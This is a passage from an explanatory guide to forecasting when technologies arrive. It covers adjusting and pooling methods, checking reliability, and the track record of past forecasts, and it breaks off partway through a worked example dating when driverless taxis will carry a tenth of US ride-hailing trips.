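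The retailer's upward changes doubled the average error from 32% to 65%, but its staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than likely sales. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) report in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* that forecasters often build stock targets into their forecasts even when told not to. People who forecast technology can make the same mistake. An official who fears that a code-breaking computer will arrive before the government has replaced its encryption may shift the forecast a few years earlier to be safe. It is better to leave the forecast alone and plan for a date that has, say, a 5% chance of being too late.

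In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and got less encouraging results. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. They found little evidence that staff made good use of relevant information the software lacked. Staff seemed to react to irrelevant cues instead.

The companies in the 2006 analysis were forecasting a week or a month ahead, and soon learned the result. Someone adjusting a date for 2040 gets no such feedback and has no obvious reason to do better. The bias towards good news probably carries over, but its direction depends on the person. For an enthusiast, bringing the date forward is like raising a sales forecast. A company that expects to lose business to the new technology may prefer a late date. In each case, the adjustment the forecaster would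 welcome needs closer checking. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording a reason for every change. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four they observed collected the information effectively.

### A physical limit on processor speeds

Processor clock speeds stopped rising in 2004. The industry had warned of this in its roadmaps but had not forecast it, which shows how hard it can be to judge a good argument in advance. The comments under *Model Combination and Adjustment* explain why speeds stopped rising. For decades, engineers made transistors smaller and lowered their voltage in step, so chips became faster without using more power. But a transistor leaks some current even when it is off, and the leak grows about tenfold each time engineers lower its switch-on voltage by 100 millivolts. Eventually they could not keep lowering the voltage as before. Switching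 power rises with clock speed, so higher speeds then meant more heat.

This argument would have passed the mechanism test easily. Engineers had described the leakage problem in 1974, and a 1995 paper with guidelines up to 2004 concluded that leakage would stay fairly manageable over that period. It is less clear whether the trend already reflected the problem. Engineers had overcome earlier obstacles during the long rise in speeds, so the trend partly reflected difficulties of the usual kind. But the roadmaps listed the new obstacles separately, as having no known manufacturing solution. Even that did not prove that speeds would stop rising, since engineers reduced another leak, through the transistor's insulating layer, by using new materials, and Intel launched chips with them in 2007.

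A forecaster in 2001 could have handled this with two scenarios. Suppose the trend gave an 80% chance of a 10-gigahertz processor by 2010, and the forecaster thought the chance would be only 5% if nobody solved the leakage problem. With a 40% chance that nobody would, the estimate is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 5% = 50%.

These figures are invented, but they show how a forecaster could take the warning seriously without claiming to know that the trend would break. A table with one projected speed per year can't show that uncertainty.

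Memory is a poor guide to how strong the argument looked at the time. One reader recalled that people in his circles had found the limit obvious, while another remembered talk in the trade press of 10 or 20 gigahertz in the foreseeable future. A dated note of the argument, with the probability the forecaster gave it, would show how strong it looked to that forecaster.

### A lower threshold for breaking encryption

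An argument can also change the threshold without changing the trend. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million noisy qubits with an error rate of 0.1%. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut that estimate by a factor of at least 20. The new estimate didn't improve any quantum computer, so it gave no reason to change the growth rate of qubit counts.

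A factor of 20 is about 4.3 doublings. If the number of qubits doubles every two years, the crossing date comes more than eight years earlier, and if it doubles every year, just over four years earlier. The forecaster should apply this shift to the trend extrapolation and then pool the forecasts again. Multiplying the pooled odds by some ratio would mean guessing the size of an effect that can be calculated. It would also count the improvement twice if another method in the pool, such as an expert survey, already assumed that algorithms would get better.

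A new qubit requirement has to be compared with a forecast's threshold in the same units. Sevilla and Riedel's 2020 forecast set its threshold at about 4,100 logical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå's design needs 3*n* + 0.002*n* log₂ *n* logical qubits for an *n*-bit number, or about 6,200 for RSA-2048, yet they estimate that its number of qubits multiplied by its running time is a hundredth of comparable earlier estimates. A forecaster can't simply divide the 4,100 by 20, because a more efficient design can need more logical qubits. In physical qubits, the 2020 threshold was about 16 million at an error rate of 0.1%, so a requirement of one million at the same error rate is 16 times lower, a difference of four doublings. The definition of the event should also state how long the computer may take, since a design can often use fewer qubits by running for longer.

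The number of qubits required may fall again. Between the two papers, it halved about every 17 months. Suppose that a machine now needs a thousand times more qubits than today's machines have, and that the number available doubles every two years. The wait is about 20 years if the requirement stays fixed, but just over eight if it keeps halving every 17 months. Two estimates are too few to establish a trend, and the requirement can't keep falling forever, so a forecaster could treat these as two scenarios and give each a probability.

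### When the event has no precedent

The leakage problem and the new algorithm both concerned machines that engineers understood well. People disagree much more about arguments for unprecedented events. Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes both sides of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson.

Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works better for problems that resemble many earlier ones, especially where people tend to be optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common. But he thinks it leads only to arguments about which past cases are similar when it is applied to "new things under the Sun", where the underlying causes have changed. He recommends a weak inside view, in which forecasters picture the causal process and draw loose, qualitative conclusions only where one conclusion has much more support than the alternatives.

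Hanson replies that inventing new mechanisms and theories is far too easy, so people need to test them. Testing is easiest on nearby problems, which people already know a lot about. For distant problems, he would rely on concepts that have worked well on nearby ones. He prefers categories that a substantial community of researchers has found useful on related problems, though he does not claim that there is one true analogy.

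The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. A weak inside view rarely supports a precise date, or even a precise ratio. If the forecaster can only say that the evidence favours an early date by somewhere between 1.5 and 4 times, the 45% estimate rises to somewhere between 55% and 77%, and the forecaster should report that range. Hanson's condition still allows some strong arguments. The physics of leakage was well established, and engineers had studied it in working transistors, so an argument based on it could override decades of rising clock speeds. A new theory of how a technology will transform the economy has no such support. Hanson's condition is the better default, because a mechanism that nobody has tested can be used to justify almost any date. But if an event does depend on something new, a forecaster who follows the condition will be late to recognise this.

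Holden Karnofsky offers another way to limit such arguments in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, written for the charity evaluator GiveWell. Sequence thinking means following one chain of reasoning and accepting its conclusion. Cluster thinking means considering several perspectives and limiting the influence of each according to how robust it is, or how likely its conclusion is to survive more information and thought. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another then gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

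Karnofsky worries mainly that one bad estimate can ruin an argument with many steps. He cites Hanson's case for having one's body frozen after death, which rests on ten propositions that Hanson considers 50% to 80% likely each. If one of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true, or if Hanson has left out an unlikely condition, the calculation is completely wrong. Karnofsky also holds arguments with strange conclusions to a higher standard.

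Ordinary probability gives a result similar to capping an argument, so the cap is less arbitrary than it may look. Suppose an argument implies that the evidence is 10 times as likely if the event comes by 2035 than if it doesn't. Taken at face value, the argument raises the merged estimate from 45% to 89%. If there is an even chance that the argument is mistaken and the 45% should stand, the estimate is 67%. Making the claim 100,000 times stronger, for a ratio of a million, raises the estimate only to 72.5%, because most of the remaining doubt is about whether the argument is sound. To move the estimate further, the argument's supporters would have to show that it is more reliable, for example by testing it on a related technology.

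Karnofsky argues for cluster thinking but reports no experiment, and he recommends it for choosing between actions, not for forming accurate beliefs. He also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because explicit chains of reasoning are easier to criticise and better at producing new ideas. When a chain is robust enough, as in some engineering problems, he would rely on it alone.

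## Checking whether the combined estimate is reliable

Nobody can know in advance that a forecast is accurate unless it states something already known, as the National Academies note in their volume on forecasting disruptive technologies. But a forecaster can find out how much the estimated date depends on choices that could reasonably have been made differently, and how similar forecasts have turned out. Five checks on those choices follow, starting with the ones that take the least effort.

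### Removing methods and changing the weights

For example, a forecaster could combine a company roadmap (mean 2034) with the trend (mean 2032) and the reference class (mean 2045) from the comparison of pooling rules. Each has a standard deviation of 4 years and an equal weight in a linear pool. The forecaster then removes one method at a time and pools the other two again.

| Methods in the pool | Event has happened by 2035 | Median |
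|---|---|---|
| All three | 46% | Late 2035 |
| Without the trend | 30% | Mid-2039 |
| Without the roadmap | 39% | Mid-2038 |
| Without the reference class | 69% | Start of 2033 |

The estimated chance that the event happens by 2035 depends most on the reference class, so further checking is most worthwhile there. The table can understate the effect of the trend if the company based its roadmap on the same trend, because removing the trend alone leaves much of its influence in the pool. Removing both the trend and the roadmap moves the median to 2045 and cuts the chance by 2035 to 1%. The forecaster should remove related methods together as well as one at a time. Removing methods will not reveal an error that all of them share.

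The next check is to vary the weights and the pooling rule. Raising the reference class's weight from 20% to 50%, with the other two methods splitting the rest equally, lowers the chance of the event by 2035 from 55% to 35%. Replacing the linear pool with quantile averaging moves the median only from late 2035 to 2037, but it moves the 90% point from 2047 to 2042. The choice of rule therefore matters mainly to someone planning for a late arrival.

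Neither check has a pass mark. If the estimates range from 30% to 69%, a company that will act on any chance above 25% would act anywhere in that range, but for a company with a cut-off of 50%, the decision depends on the choice of methods. The forecaster should choose the main version before trying others, because otherwise it is easy to run twenty versions and publish the favourite.

### Running the method from an earlier date

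A backtest runs the whole procedure from a past date, including the rules for choosing cases and weights, as Farmer and Lafond did with their trend formula. If the event still hasn't happened, a backtest on the technology in question shows only whether the procedure would have expected it by now. A procedure that would have given it an 80% chance of happening by now looks doubtful, but such events still fail to happen one time in five. Running the procedure on a group of other technologies, including ones that failed, is more informative.

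The usual way to grade such tests is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome across all the technologies. The outcome is 1 if the event happened by the given date and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%.

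The score means little without a comparison, so the forecaster should also score a simple alternative, such as the reference class alone, on the same cases. If the full combination does no better, the additional methods have not improved the estimate.

Small samples limit what a backtest can show. Even if a forecaster's 80% ranges are perfectly calibrated, at least four out of ten independent outcomes will fall outside them about 12% of the time. Forecasts of one technology made in ten consecutive years provide less evidence than ten independent cases, because they share most of the years being forecast.

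In a backtest, hindsight is harder to remove than data from after the forecast date. Anyone backtesting a forecast of solar prices already knows that solar became cheap, and that knowledge may influence which measure, analogues or starting year they choose.

### A second forecaster, and signs to watch for

A second forecaster can repeat the work without seeing the first one's weights or result. If both start from the same data, comparing their results reveals arithmetic errors and differences in judgement about the weights. Letting the second forecaster find the data also tests the choice of reference class, which moved the date for perovskite solar cells by about two decades. But two people who have read the same reports can make the same mistake, so a close match is only modest evidence that the estimate is reliable.

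The second forecaster should also test the definition of the event on past cases. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, had senior US Army scientists judge whether old predictions had come true. Of the eight who judged the prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six called it entirely true, one gave it 0.7 out of 1, and one called it false. If experts can disagree about whether something has already happened, a forecast of when it will happen needs a tighter definition.

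The last check is to write down which observations in the next few years would change the estimate, and by how much. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) recommends that a claim about 2040 list the signs to expect by 2028, 2032 and 2036, so that people revise the forecast when the signs fail to appear instead of reinterpreting it.

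Suppose the combined estimate gives a 46% chance that the event happens by 2035. The forecaster expects a working pilot plant by 2029 in 80% of the futures where the event happens by 2035 and in 30% of the others. If the plant appears, the estimate rises to 69%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 20%. The chance of seeing the plant is 53%, and averaging the two revised estimates, weighted by their chances, gives 46% again. This average must always equal the original estimate, so a forecaster who would move the date earlier if the plant appears but leave it unchanged otherwise has made an error.

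The forecaster should decide beforehand how to treat such a sign if it appears after its deadline. A late sign supports a later date than a punctual one, but it is not the same as no sign at all. For example, the State of AI Report predicted in 2023 that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It graded the prediction a miss in 2024, but the prediction came true after that.

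Near-term signs test only the early part of the curve. A technology can pass every milestone to 2030 and then get stuck on a problem that nobody listed.

### What agreement and disagreement are worth

Agreement between methods is evidence only if they would probably have disagreed had they been wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that an estimate is sound, and that two methods would agree 80% of the time if it is. If the methods use separate data, they might agree only 20% of the time when the estimate is unsound, so agreement raises the forecaster's confidence from 50% to 80%. If they use the same data, they might agree 70% of the time even when it is unsound. Agreement then raises confidence only to 53%. (The effective number of methods, worked out earlier, measures the same loss in another way.)

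Wide disagreement shows that at least one method is further off than its own range suggests. The trend and the reference class give dates 13 years apart, each with a stated standard deviation of 4 years. If both standard deviations were right and the errors were independent, a gap that large would occur only about 2% of the time. It would be unremarkable if each method's error had a standard deviation of about 9 years, and the average of the two dates would then have an error of about 6.5 years. The linear pool's standard deviation of 7.6 years is therefore about right, while quantile averaging's 4 years is too small.

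A single gap between the methods' estimates is weak evidence of how large their errors are, but it comes from the case being forecast. The forecaster should look for the cause of the gap before accepting the wider range, because methods that seem to disagree may be estimating dates for different stages of the event.

### How technology forecasts have fared

Several researchers have checked old forecasts against what happened. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen. Expert methods produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened, so Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something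 will happen.

A forecast counted as a success if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years in either direction. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those 11 or more years ahead. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed them to miss by more years.

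According to New Space Economy, this work began with 310 verified forecasts. A 2012 extension extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends and those with short horizons again did better, and six of the eight methods beat a random guess.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same 30% rule to forecasts about population, energy and the economy as well as technology, all looking at least ten years ahead. Of 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, Mullins could verify 435, and about 35% of these succeeded. Of the 128 about technology, 37% succeeded. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

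| Method | Forecasts verified | Succeeded | Average error when the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 10.1 years |

The forecast horizon made little difference in this study. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The study included no short-range forecasts, so this doesn't contradict the earlier finding that short horizons are easier.

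Mullins put the success rate of a random guess at 21% and concluded that every method did better. The data don't support that conclusion for expert opinion, which had a success rate below 21%. The statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and the lack of such a result is not evidence that the method was better.

The differences between methods may also come from the documents the forecasts came from. All but one of the expert forecasts were in a single 1964 RAND report, and half the quantitative ones were from a United Nations projection of urban and rural population, which is easier to forecast than inventions. Experts also no longer had the advantage that Fye and colleagues reported, because only about a third of the events they predicted happened at all, compared with two-thirds for quantitative trends.

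Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, advises against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's study, which he had commissioned for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, partly because it treats nearly every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described which antennas would make up the deep-space stations in 1985. Mullins's team marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Another forecast put the share of Canadian women in work in 1990 at 55.2%. The actual share was 58.5%, but the team counted this near miss as a failure because it graded the forecast on the year the share first reached 55%.

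Kott and Perconti found a much higher figure. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources written in the 1990s, one of them a novel. They then asked ten Army scientists to grade the predictions within their expertise from 0 to 1. The average grade was 0.76. Predictions about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

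That 0.76 isn't comparable to Fye and colleagues' 14%, although Kott and Perconti compare them. They gave a forecast full marks if the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even as a tested prototype. A technology that arrived in 2001 therefore counted as a complete success, though it would have failed a test of timing. They also dropped the forecasts' original caveats and did not count technologies that nobody predicted. As they acknowledge, missing an important weapon can be as serious as predicting one that never comes.

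*What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) also found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate. A panel graded 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. It judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct. Albright attributes this to costs in those fields, which were already falling steadily in 1967. If that is right, a forecast based on a long, steady trend deserves more weight than a forecast for a technology without one.

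In 2021, Meng, Way and colleagues compared expert surveys on energy technology costs with models based on Moore's and Wright's laws, checking both against the costs observed in 2019 for six technologies. The models' ranges contained the observed cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central estimates were closer. Both methods underestimated progress for almost every technology, so pooling them would not have removed the error.

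In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar bias in its own panel. Recent benchmark results suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. This is a reason to put more probability on early dates for AI passing tests, but a weaker reason to move the panel's 2050 median earlier for AI that outperforms professionals across the economy, because progress on benchmarks can differ from progress in paid work.

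### Why the long-range record settles little

Muehlhauser tried to learn how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, and concluded that he could learn little from the historical record. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, and its accuracy depends on whether wide access means thousands of users or billions. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody kept the statistics needed to check them.

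Even forecasts that can be graded rarely come with probabilities. If half of someone's predictions come true, we can't tell whether they were well calibrated at 50% confidence or poorly calibrated at 90%. There is usually no simple baseline either, so a high score may only mean the questions were easy. And if nobody planned to check the answers, the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found no large and varied collection of long-range forecasts that avoided all these problems.

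Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems, but mainly at shorter horizons. In his *Expert Political Judgment* project, experts gave probabilities for political and economic events. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points for questions one or two years ahead, and by about 16 points for longer questions, usually three to five years ahead. Their ability to tell which events would happen fell more. Their probabilities explained about 16% of the variation in outcomes for the shorter questions and about 13% for the longer ones. Muehlhauser had expected a bigger drop, because people often cite the project as showing that expert accuracy declines towards chance after five years.

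Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project produced much of the evidence about superforecasters, but most of its forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. In a note to the essay, Open Philanthropy reproduces an unpublished chart from the project that covers about a year. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance at judging which side of 50% the answer would fall on. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and were roughly as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser says this is compatible with a slow decline in accuracy at longer horizons, but the chart is too short to rule out a steep one.

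Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that Open Philanthropy's forecasts about its own grants were no less accurate over longer horizons. It is unclear whether this also applies to forecasts about new technologies, because grant staff can choose to make long-range forecasts only about things that change slowly.

A forecaster therefore can't claim to be calibrated for a date twenty years away, whatever the method. Muehlhauser responded by continuing to make long-range forecasts with probabilities attached, so that someone can eventually score them.

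### Signs of an unreliable estimate

Readers can spot some faults in a published forecast without its data. One is a final range narrower than the spread of the inputs. Averaging the quantiles of the trend, roadmap and reference class forecasts gives an 80% range from late 2031 to early 2042, about ten years. The methods' central dates span 13 years, and the reference class's central date lies outside the range. The linear pool's 80% range is about 18 years wide. A range narrower than the spread of the inputs can be right if the inputs are independent, noisy measurements of the same quantity, but the forecaster has to show that they are.

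Another warning sign is an estimated date that stays the same distance away at every revision. Some delay is normal, because each year without the event rules out the earliest dates. For example, the lognormal curve used at the start has a median of 2034 when viewed from 2026. If four years pass with neither the event nor any other news, the median should move to the middle of 2034, a delay of about seven months. A forecaster who says in 2030 that the event is still eight years away has moved the date four years later, and should be able to name the setback that caused the change.

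Sometimes a median date keeps moving later for a legitimate reason. If the yearly chance is a constant 5%, the median stays between 13 and 14 years away for as long as the event hasn't happened. But a forecaster who believes the chance is constant should state that rate, and should ask whether it is too high given how many years have passed without the event.

A forecaster who keeps revising the estimate in the same direction may be reacting too slowly. If each of the last five updates made the estimated date a year earlier, and the forecaster expects the next update to do the same, they should move the date earlier now.

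A changing definition can also make the estimate hard to check. If the threshold rises whenever the technology gets close to it, successive dates refer to different events, and comparing them doesn't show whether the forecaster was right. The original definition should stay in the record with its own date, even if a better one replaces it.

A combined estimate can also be stated more precisely than the checks support. In the three-method example, removing any one method moves the median by about three to four years, so a date of "September 2035" would be far too exact. "Probably in the 2030s, with about a one-in-three chance of later" is closer to what that combined estimate can support.

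## A full example: when driverless taxis will carry a tenth of US ride-hailing trips

Driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in more than a dozen American cities, so there is some data for all four dating methods. The data are public but patchy, as they usually are for a technology at this stage, and several inputs below are guesses.

### The event and today's share

The event is the first calendar quarter in which cars with no driver or safety monitor on board carry at least 10% of paid ride-hailing trips in the United States. Trips sold through any app count, but food deliveries don't. The event belongs to the wide adoption stage, and all waiting times are measured from 1 December 2026.

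Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, carries nearly all driverless passengers in the US. The Verge's *Waymo hits 100K* and the forecasting service FutureSearch give most of the figures in the table. The December figure comes from an investor's letter cited by The Daily Upside, and the February figure comes from Waymo (2026).

| Date | Waymo's paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
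| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| December 2025 | 450,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" |

Waymo has not raised its headline figure since March. FutureSearch infers from the growth in Waymo's fleet and mileage that the figure is now between 550,000 and 700,000. But mileage may be a poor guide to the number of rides. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found that Waymo drove 18% more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides, and that 47.9% of its miles had no passenger. An estimate of 600,000 therefore seems safer than the midpoint of FutureSearch's range, 625,000.

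Waymo had 4,488 cars in November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), so its 600,000 rides a week work out at about 134 per car. Its rivals are much smaller. Tesla has a few hundred robotaxis, according to The Daily Upside, and Amazon's Zoox was still running pilot areas in Las Vegas and San Francisco this spring, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Uber (2026) expects about 700 driverless vehicles on its app by the end of the year, but some are Waymo's and some may be abroad. Allowing 50,000 rides a week for all the rivals together brings the total to 650,000.

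Nobody publishes a regular count of all US ride-hailing trips. Axios' *What robotaxis will mean for Uber and Lyft drivers* (2025) reports an estimate by the research firm S&P Global Mobility of 3.6 billion in 2024 and a projection of 15 billion in 2040, which implies growth of a little over 9% a year. At that pace, Americans now take about 86 million trips a week. Lyft offers a rough check. It gave 273.5 million rides in the third quarter, according to Kollmann (2026), in *Lyft Stock Hits the Brakes After Q3 Earnings*, and Axios puts its market share at about a quarter, so the total would be about 83 million a week. (Lyft's count includes some rides outside the United States.)

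Driverless taxis therefore carry 0.65/86, or about 0.76%, of trips. The share has to rise 13-fold, and its natural logarithm by ln(10/0.76) ≈ 2.58.

Waymo's service is concentrated in California, where it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September, more than half of its total. Donnelly cites state figures of 300 to 320 million Uber and Lyft trips a year there, so Waymo already has almost 6% of California's market. But the state accounts for only about 8% of US trips, so even if every ride there were driverless, that alone would not bring the national share to 10%.

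### The trend

The whole ride-hailing market grows by about 0.09 a year in logarithms. Subtracting this from the growth rate of driverless rides, also in logarithms, gives the growth rate of their share. Dividing 2.58 by that rate gives the waiting time in years.

| Period used for the rate | Growth of rides | Growth of share | Years to 10% | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to November 2026 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 2.9 | Late 2029 |
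| April 2025 to November 2026 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 5.5 | Mid-2032 |
| September 2025 to September 2026, California only | 0.41 | 0.32 | 8.1 | Early 2035 |
| March to November 2026 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 13.6 | Mid-2040 |

Growth has slowed steadily, which violates the usual error formula's assumption that these rates scatter randomly around one true value. The last row also depends almost entirely on the guess of 600,000 rides. With a guess of 700,000, its waiting time drops to six years.

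A central rate of 0.40 lies between the second and third rows. Doubling it to 0.80 gives a fast case slightly below the rate over the full record, and halving it to 0.20 gives a slow case close to the rate since March. The trend gives a 10% chance of reaching a tenth of trips by early 2030 (3.2 years away), a 50% chance by spring 2033 (6.5 years) and a 90% chance by late 2039 (12.9 years).

### Uber's early growth as an analogue

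Uber's growth is a useful comparison because ride-hailing was also once a new way to get a taxi. Uber's trips worldwide rose from 268 million in the first quarter of 2016 to 1 billion in the last quarter of 2017, according to Backlinko, which compiles the company's published figures. That is growth of 0.75 a year. If driverless rides grew that fast, their share would reach 10% in 2.58/(0.75 − 0.09) = 3.9 years.

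Uber's growth later slowed. In the third quarter of 2026 it handled 4.06 billion trips, about 15 times as many as in early 2016, so its growth over those ten and a half years averaged 0.26 a year. At that rate, driverless taxis would need about 15 years.

The pandemic explains part of the slowdown. Uber's American customers took about 1.3 billion trips in 2018 (Newcomer and Chapman, 2019, *Uber Reports 3,000 Sexual Assault Claims Last Year*), but only a little over 1.8 billion in 2021 and 2022 together, by Uber's own count. In Massachusetts, yearly rides did not pass their 2019 level until 2025, according to the state's *2025 Rideshare Data Report*. The pandemic years are worth keeping in the record because something else could interrupt the growth of driverless taxis.

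The fast rate gives the 10% point and the slow rate gives the 90% point. The median is midway between them on a logarithmic scale, at 7.7 years. The 10%, 50% and 90% dates are therefore autumn 2030, mid-2034 and early 2042. Food deliveries and expansion into new countries raised Uber's worldwide growth, which biases the estimate towards earlier dates. But Uber in 2016 was already more than 30 times the size of today's driverless services, and small services usually find it easier to grow quickly, which biases the estimate towards later dates.

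### A diffusion curve with an outside ceiling

Fitting a diffusion curve to Waymo's own figures gives an implausibly low ceiling. The counts for May 2024, April 2025 and March 2026 are about eleven months apart, and a logistic curve through 50,000, 250,000 and 500,000 rides a week levels off at 583,000. At that level, driverless taxis would never carry even 1% of US ride-hailing trips. Ceilings fitted to early data often have this problem.

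The ceiling has to come from other evidence. *Brave New Autonomous World Takes Shape On America's Highways* reproduces a Goldman Sachs note with data from the firm Yipit, in which Waymo's share of rides in San Francisco reached 30% in the 20 months after its full launch. *Google's Waymo seen capturing 10% of U.S. rideshare trips by 2030* (2025) reports a June 2025 Wells Fargo forecast that Waymo's markets would cover 57% of US ride-hailing demand by 2030. If Waymo then expanded no further and every market matched San Francisco, the national ceiling would be 0.57 × 30%, or about 17%. Extending San Francisco's share to the whole country gives 30%. S&P expects robotaxis to carry about half of all trips in 2040, which requires a higher ceiling, say 60%.

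For a ceiling *M* and an early growth rate *b*, the time for the share to rise from 0.76% to 10% is

*t* = [ ln(10/(*M* − 10)) − ln(0.76/(*M* − 0.76)) ] / *b*,

with *M* in percent.

| Ceiling | *b* = 0.80 | *b* = 0.44 | *b* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 4.3 years | 7.8 years | 13.7 years |
| 30% | 3.7 | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| 60% | 3.4 | 6.3 | 11.0 |

The middle growth rate is set so that a curve with a 60% ceiling matches S&P's figure of half of all trips in 2040. The higher rate allows for a return to fast growth, and the lower one for a further slowdown. With a 50% chance for the middle rate, 25% for each of the others, and equal chances for the ceilings, the 10%, 50% and 90% points are about 3.7, 6.7 and 12 years away, which gives mid-2030, mid-2033 and the start of 2039. These dates are almost the same as the trend's, but the agreement means little because both methods start from the same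 0.76% share and use similar growth rates.

### Known timelines

Gross and colleagues found that 13 technologies took a median of 32 years to go from a laboratory prototype to 20% of peak use. If driverless taxis eventually carry half of US ride-hailing trips, a tenth of those trips will be 20% of their peak, the same end point the study used.

The starting point is less clear. Brooks first sat through a talk showing a self-driving car on a freeway near Munich in 1987. That was more than 39 years ago, which leaves the technologies that took 40, 44, 46, 55 and 69 years. The first would put the event in 2027, which the size of today's fleet rules out. The others give 2031, 2033, 2042 and 2056, with a median between 2037 and 2038. If the clock starts instead at the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars that Brooks credits with making them seem practical, the 32-year median gives 2039.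 (It gives 2046 with the correction for LED lights.)

A forecast with a 10% chance by early 2031, 50% by late 2037 and 90% by mid-2055 fits these four cases. These dates correspond to waits of 4.2, 11 and about 29 years.

Permits and vehicles could delay the event further. Permits can come quickly where a state is willing. Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* reports that Nevada's transport regulator announced its approval in August 2026, and Waymo opened to the public in Las Vegas the next month. Hubbard reports that Waymo received permission in August to expand into areas covering 18 counties in California, but that it described the rollout as gradual.

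Supplying enough cars is a larger task. At 134 rides per car per week, carrying a tenth of today's trips would take about 64,000 cars. The market will keep growing, so reaching 10% at the end of 2030 would take about 92,000, or 20 times Waymo's present fleet. Oh mentions reports of a supply deal with Hyundai that could multiply Waymo's December 2025 fleet of about 3,000 cars by 18, to about 54,000. Reaching 10% at the end of 2035 would take about 144,000 cars. Even S&P Global Mobility (2025), which expects autonomous vehicle sales to grow slowly, forecasts US sales of 85,000 in 2035 alone. Limited production could therefore prevent an early date, but probably not one in the mid-2030s.

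### Company targets and past misses

This forecast uses hype only as a reason to check what companies have promised. In December 2025, Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to 1 million rides a week by the end of 2026. With a month left, it has probably reached about 600,000 a week. FutureSearch gives a 10% chance that the next published figure will exceed 880,000.

Earlier targets were much less accurate. In 2016 Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Analysts outside the industry have also been too optimistic. Goldman Sachs acknowledges that higher levels of automation have arrived more slowly than it forecast in 2022, partly because of technical limits and regulation.

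Wells Fargo forecast that Waymo would carry 3.5% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 10% by the end of 2030. Waymo's share would have to rise almost fivefold from today's level to reach 3.5%. The bank also expected 18 million rides in 2025, but Waymo had counted just over 14 million by December. Goldman Sachs once forecast about 35,000 robotaxis, an 8% share of the US market and $7 billion in revenue for 2030. Its *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026) raises the 2030 revenue forecast to $19 billion.

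The pool excludes these forecasts. The analysts had much the same Waymo data that the trend is based on, and they relied partly on the company's expansion plans, so including their forecasts would count the same evidence again.

### Pooling the four estimates

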